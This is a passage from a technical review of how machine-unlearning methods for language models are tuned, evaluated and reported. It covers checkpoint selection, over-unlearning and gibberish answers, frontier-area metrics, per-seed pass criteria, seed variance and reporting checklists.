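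The argument holds for the content of the forget set, which contains every secret to be removed, but not for its wording. People will ask about the same facts in ways that no test contains, and a developer who tunes on one phrasing may suppress only that phrasing. TOFU's own test reuses the training questions, so Dorna and colleagues evaluate on paraphrased ones. The retain set is only a small sample of everything the model should still be able to do, so testing retention still requires held-out examples, such as the 400 that Wang, Han and colleagues set aside.

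Comparing methods requires more separation between checkpoint selection and final evaluation than choosing one model to deploy. The best score from 27 trials overstates the model's quality, and a method with more settings to tune has more chances of a high score by luck. *H2DF* chose its MUSE checkpoints on the 200-example screen and fixed the selection rule before the full evaluation. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* tunes only on results from the training data. Dorna and colleagues leave open whether the measures used for selection must differ from those used for the final ranking.

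The papers agree more on measures that need a retrained model. Wang, Han and colleagues exclude them as too hard to compute. Dorna and colleagues compute them for the ranking but refuse to tune on them, because developers rarely have a retrained model. For the same reason, they refuse to tune on unseen text drawn from exactly the same source as the forget set.

This makes the tuning realistic, but it also removes the only scores in their set that detect over-unlearning, with the consequences seen in the two rankings. *H2DF* suggests, as a compromise, using unseen text that resembles the forget set. How well this works depends on how many such texts there are and how similar they are, and adding more texts does not correct for a poor match. By a standard bound that the paper cites, 200 texts place a percentile within about 10 points of its true position with 95% confidence, and 1,521 texts,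 the number in its calibration set, place it within 3.5 points. A benchmark can still use its retrained model to check whether a selection rule that does not use that model picks checkpoints close to it.

Dorna and colleagues also criticize Wang, Han and colleagues for measuring both forgetting and utility by extraction strength alone. They argue that it can't detect over-unlearning and leaves out general abilities, particularly fluency on the forget set. The criticism is fair, because calibration rejects a collapsed model only if its retained score fails the threshold. A model that has collapsed everywhere fails it, but if only the forget-set answers have turned to gibberish, the retained score stays high, the search accepts an $\alpha$ of 1, and the forget score is a perfect zero. The quick tests in *UnlearningSoup* have the same weakness, although that paper's final evaluation includes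 a language model's judgment of the answers.

Extraction strength ranked first in Dorna and colleagues' own test of metrics, but the test included few if any broken models, so it provides little evidence that the metric is reliable for them. To see whether a metric detects knowledge, they compared 30 models fine-tuned on the forget-set facts with 30 fine-tuned without them. For the robustness tests, the 20% limit had already excluded the badly damaged models. They acknowledge that their procedure shares some of the limitations they criticize, to a smaller degree.

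### An order of checks

Partial damage is hard to see in a composite score, and limits alone don't identify the best of the checkpoints that pass. It makes sense to apply limits first, starting with the tests that take the least compute, and then rank the remaining checkpoints.

1. **Fix the reference points before the sweep.** Score the original model on every measure, set aside retain data and paraphrased questions that no run will train on, and measure how well the model predicts similar text it never saw.
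2. **Discard checkpoints that have lost too much utility.** Correct multiple-choice scores for guessing, and set a separate limit for topics close to the forget set. A loss of 20% is a generous upper bound.
3. **Discard checkpoints with incoherent forget-set answers.** Run a gibberish classifier over the answers and read a sample, watching for repeated refusals. Keep this as a separate limit, so that strong forgetting cannot compensate for it.
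4. **Discard checkpoints that still know the content.** The level of unseen text serves as the threshold. Test the paraphrased questions as well as the original ones.
5. **Of the rest, take the checkpoint closest to that level,** not the one furthest below it. If several are about equally close, prefer the one with the highest utility.
6. **Run the expensive tests on two or three finalists.** These include the 4-bit copy, a short attempt at relearning, and judged answers. Yüce and colleagues likewise waited until they had fixed the settings before they measured MMLU, repetitiveness and a win rate against the original model. They gave no credit for improvements over the original, since unlearning is not supposed to produce any.

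If no checkpoint passes step 4, mixing the original weights into one that forgot too much may produce a usable model. The mixture then goes through the process again from step 2. If no mixture passes, the sweep needs different settings or a different loss.

The eight methods that Dorna and colleagues compared allow a rough test of this order of steps. A limit of 20% on the utility score leaves AltPO, IdkDPO, NPO, SimNPO and IdkNLL. The target is the retrained model's forgetting score of 0.31. IdkNLL has forgotten too little at 0.08, and SimNPO is the closest of the others at 0.32. SimNPO also ranks first when privacy scores are included, though these steps did not use them. The test takes its target from the retrained model, whereas a developer would have to estimate that number from unseen text.

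## Reporting a run so that others can judge it

In the MUSE results on news articles, plain gradient ascent made the model lose all the knowledge it was meant to keep. *Forget What Comes Next* repeated the task with many more settings and found one where the model reproduced the articles no more closely than the retrained model does and kept 83% of its original utility. The two results do not conflict, because MUSE reported only one checkpoint per method.

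If a paper reports only one result per method, readers cannot tell whether the loss function is poor, the learning rate was wrong, the run went on too long or the seed was unlucky. They also cannot tell how many other runs the researchers tried.

### The whole frontier

*Forget What Comes Next* reports the entire trade-off frontier for each method it tests. The paper introduces PINT, which trains the model until its internal state after a piece of forget-set text reveals little about the next token. It compares PINT with six other methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, on eight tasks.

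The researchers started the search for each method from published settings. They widened the ranges in both directions until the runs extended from a model that had hardly changed to one that had reached the target level of forgetting. They added values in between where a small change in a setting had a sharp effect. In all, they ran about 2,400 settings, an average of 43 for each method on each task, using roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs.

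They rank the methods by the area under the frontier. Let $m$ be a run's forget score, $m_0$ the original model's score and $m^*$ the target, usually the retrained model's score. Let $U$ be the run's utility and $U_0$ the original utility. Each run gets two numbers,

$$f = \min\left(1,\ \frac{m_0-m}{m_0-m^*}\right), \qquad u = \min\left(1,\ \frac{U}{U_0}\right),$$

with MMLU scores corrected for guessing. The area is then

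$$A = \int_0^1 \max\{u_i : f_i \ge x\}\,dx,$$

where $i$ runs over all of the method's runs. It is 1 if some run reaches the target without losing utility, and 0 if no run forgets anything.

Suppose a method has three runs, which get 30%, 70% and 100% of the way to the target and keep 99%, 95% and 60% of utility. The area is $0.3\times0.99+0.4\times0.95+0.3\times0.60=0.86$. With the last run alone it would be 0.60. An extra run can raise the area but never lower it, so a longer search favors a method. The area therefore means little unless the number of runs is reported with it.

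PINT had an average area of 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90. It was the best method, or within 1% of the best, on six of the eight tasks. All the frontier runs share one random seed, and the best runs are selected using the same scores that are reported, so luck inflates every area. A gap of 1% between two methods could easily be chance.

The ranking also depends on how forgetting is scored. On the MUSE news articles, PINT matched the retrained model's level of word-for-word reproduction while keeping 91% of its utility. In the same runs, no method reached the retrained model's level on questions about the articles while keeping more than two thirds of its utility.

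Broken answers to forget-set questions do not reduce the area, because $f$ cannot exceed 1 and TOFU's utility score leaves out the forget set. This is a problem for PINT, which at its strongest published setting mostly gives empty answers, and these count as complete forgetting.

The paper does print these answers for three questions from the 10% task, at weak, moderate and strong settings, so readers can check them. The moderate setting has the ROUGE closest to the retrained model's, yet one of its three answers is gibberish that begins "au, su, reader, dis inquirin'". For the main example, the researchers used the first question that the original model answers exactly as in its training data and that the retrained model cannot answer. A rule like this keeps authors from searching for a flattering example.

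Tracing a frontier doesn't have to take thousands of runs. On the MUSE news articles, gradient difference took 41 minutes to train for ten epochs, and one evaluation took less than three minutes. Evaluating every epoch instead of only the last would have added nine points to the plot and taken about 24 more minutes. The paper evaluated models this frequently on only one task, with nine runs per method and an evaluation every 25 steps.

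Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, had already computed an area from the checkpoints of a single gradient ascent run. They plot retained knowledge against knowledge of the forget set, each divided by its starting value, and measure the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that the two fall at the same rate. Using a single run takes much less compute, but it does not show what the method would do at another learning rate.

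### A verdict for each checkpoint

A method can have the largest area without producing a single acceptable model. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, set fixed conditions for acceptance. They fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 records, then tried to remove 200 of them, and repeated the whole experiment with three seeds. A checkpoint passes if it meets all of these conditions:

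- A membership test separates the forget set from unseen records about as well as chance, with an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on the forget set has risen at least half as much as it does with retraining, and the loss on the retain set has moved by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Perplexity on the retain set and on held-out text has risen by at most 10%.
- The run finished without an infinite or undefined loss, and no batch had a loss above 20.

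A 10% rise in perplexity adds 0.095 to the average loss per token. For the Qwen model in ShadowBench, a 10% limit would let utility perplexity rise from 5.0 to 5.5, whereas Maharjan and Liu allowed it to reach 100. Every checkpoint that the selection rules picked from their grid would exceed the 10% limit. The limit on batch loss is much looser. Guessing uniformly among 128,000 tokens gives a loss of 11.8, so a loss of 20 means the run has diverged.

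Gulati and Wunder judge the checkpoint from each seed separately. A setting passes if all three checkpoints pass, fails if all three fail, and is otherwise inconclusive. They never judge an average, because no model with the average scores exists. If perplexity changes by factors of 0.95, 1.02 and 1.30, the average of 1.09 is within the limit, but the third model fails. In their experiments, gradient ascent with retain training at a learning rate of $2.6\times10^{-5}$ met the loss and perplexity conditions on average, but only one checkpoint met both, and none passed the membership test.

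On the data where the membership test was valid, no setting passed for gradient ascent with retain training, NPO with retain training, or SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree on the forget set. The retrained model passed with all three seeds, so the conditions can be met. Four of the seven strengths of gradient ascent tested had an average membership score close to chance and so appeared to have forgotten the records, but their perplexity on the retain set had risen by average factors of between 13 and 49 million.

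The membership test was not valid on the other dataset, which contains book excerpts, because the unseen books came from a different population. Even the retrained models had AUCs of 0.12 and 0.26. When the unseen records came from the same source, the retrained Qwen model's AUC rose to 0.52. Unseen text can therefore be a misleading reference if its source differs. In the corrected comparison, one gradient ascent setting scored 0.501, closer to chance than the retrained model, although two of that setting's three runs had collapsed.

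These results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained with low-rank adapters for at most 100 updates, and larger models may do better. Gulati and Wunder describe their thresholds as engineering tolerances. None of the conditions involves generated text, so someone would still need to read the answers from a checkpoint that passed.

### Which part of the experiment to repeat

Researchers often repeat the unlearning run several times from the same trained model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show why this can give false confidence. Suppose they train $I$ models with different seeds and unlearn each one $J$ times. The variance of the average score is

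$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where the two terms are the variance due to training and to unlearning. If both equal 1, ten unlearning runs from one model give a variance of 1.1, while one run from each of ten models gives 0.2.

Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers, but they also unlearned TOFU's 1% task from five separately trained 1B Llama models. With gradient ascent, utility and forget quality both varied over nearly their full range. Each model had only one unlearning run, so this spread mixes variance from training with variance from unlearning. Training each model took about ten minutes, so using extra training seeds is practical at this size.

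A developer unlearning one particular model needs to repeat only the unlearning. Training seeds matter for claims about a method in general.

Late checkpoints probably need more repeated runs than early ones. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the 95% confidence intervals over four seeds were narrow for the first few steps and then steadily widened.

Repeating a comparison can also show whether a method won only because its search was lucky. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) gives every method its own full search on each model, fixes the winning settings, reruns them with five seeds, and reports only the reruns. Sondej and colleagues first reported the average of the best 10 of 30 trials, which they acknowledge is optimistic. They then repeated the comparison with the median trial, and their method stayed ahead. *Contrastive Representation Shaping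 for LLM Unlearning* reports single runs in its main tables to save compute, but checks one representative comparison with three seeds. The gain in that check was 0.100, with a margin of 0.003, but the other comparisons may vary more.

### How widely the model changed

The globally destructive checkpoints form one of four classes into which Ataee and Triantafillou sort unlearned models. To measure sensitivity, they average the squared gradient of the loss for each weight over a set of texts $C$. If $F(C;\theta)$ is the list of these averages, the shift from the original weights $\theta$ to the unlearned weights $\theta'$ is

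$$\Delta(C)=\frac{\|F(C;\theta)-F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|}\times 100\%.$$

The class depends on the shifts on the forget set, related material and general text. If several conditions in the table apply, the first one determines the class. The last two columns cover twelve methods used to unlearn hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Class | Condition | Methods | Perplexity on general text, relative to the original |
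|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | All three shifts are below 1.5% | 3 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| Globally destructive | The shift on general text is above 1% and at least 75% of the larger of the other two | 4, including gradient ascent and gradient difference | $10^2$ to $10^{29}$ |
| Partially localized | The shift is larger on the forget set than on related material | RMU | 1.0 |
| Collateral dominant | The shift on related material is at least as large as on the forget set | 4, including NPO | 1.0 to 1.1 |

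The 75% threshold is based on a gap in the data. Among 65 combinations of method and model that had changed noticeably, none had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85.

Relative perplexity is an indirect check on fluency that does not affect the class and can conflict with it. One method in the no-op class raised perplexity on general text by 70%, which would exceed the 10% limit. NPO raised perplexity by only about 10% on general text, but by a factor of $10^{30}$ on related material. A report therefore needs to include both the class and the perplexity ratio for all three kinds of text.

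Knowing a checkpoint's class also helps readers interpret relearning attacks. Ataee and Triantafillou attacked checkpoints with a short attempt at relearning. The destructive ones regained at most about one percentage point of accuracy on the forgotten material, while RMU and the collateral-dominant ones regained between 6 and 30 points. Without the class, a reader could mistake the most badly damaged models for the ones that had forgotten most securely.

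A class describes only one checkpoint, so it cannot describe a method as a whole. RMU was partially localized on the Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B. Some classes are also uncertain. For gradient ascent, the shift on general text was 15%, plus or minus 16 points. On TOFU, most runs had almost no measurable effect, so the classes are not very informative there.

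### A reporting list

Reports should include the runs that the selection rule rejected. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) consider only methods with a retain-set perplexity below 10 and rank them by how much forgotten content still leaks. On one TOFU task, their own method leaked on 47% of prompts. A rival leaked on only 38% but was excluded because its perplexity was 79. The paper reports both results, so readers can apply a different limit. The grid that Maharjan and Liu published also lets readers do this.

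The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to declare thresholds and budgets in advance, record how they generated the text, and distinguish failed tests from tests they did not run. The following list combines proposals like these with conclusions from the evidence.

| What to report | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Search ranges, the number of trials for each method, and rejected runs | Mistaking poor tuning for a poor method, or a long search for a good one | Ranges and budgets are proposals from the literature; a trial count for each method is inferred from how the area behaves |
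| The selection rule, its numerical limits and the data it used | Choosing a broken checkpoint, or reporting a score that selection has inflated | Proposed; *H2DF* fixed its rule before the full evaluation |
| Scores over the steps, with the sum of the learning rates | Taking a brief peak for a stable result | Several papers plot scores by epoch; closer spacing and the learning-rate sum are inferred |
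| Forget-set fluency as a separate score | Counting gibberish as forgetting | Dorna and colleagues include it in a composite; reporting it separately is inferred |
| Unedited answers chosen by a fixed rule, with the generation settings | Showing only flattering examples | *Forget What Comes Next* uses such rules, and the survey asks for the settings; the sample size below is inferred |
| The result for every seed, and whether the seed changed training or only unlearning | Hiding a collapsed run in an average | Proposed by Gulati and Wunder and Lanyon and colleagues |

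Plots by epoch can also be fairer to slow methods. In *DP2Unlearning* (2025), some runs start with low forget quality and low utility and approach the retrained model only in later epochs. Some papers already score fluency separately, such as *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026), which includes it among its TOFU measures.

Papers usually print too few sample answers to rule out broken text. If three randomly chosen answers are all coherent, up to 63% of the model's answers could still be incoherent at 95% confidence. Twenty coherent answers lower that bound to 14%, and 59 lower it to 5%. TOFU's 1% task has only 40 questions, so a paper can print every answer in an appendix. Printing them all matters most when the researchers do not release the model. *H2DF*, for example, publishes its code, settings and scores but not its weights or adapters, so readers must repeat the training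 to see other answers.
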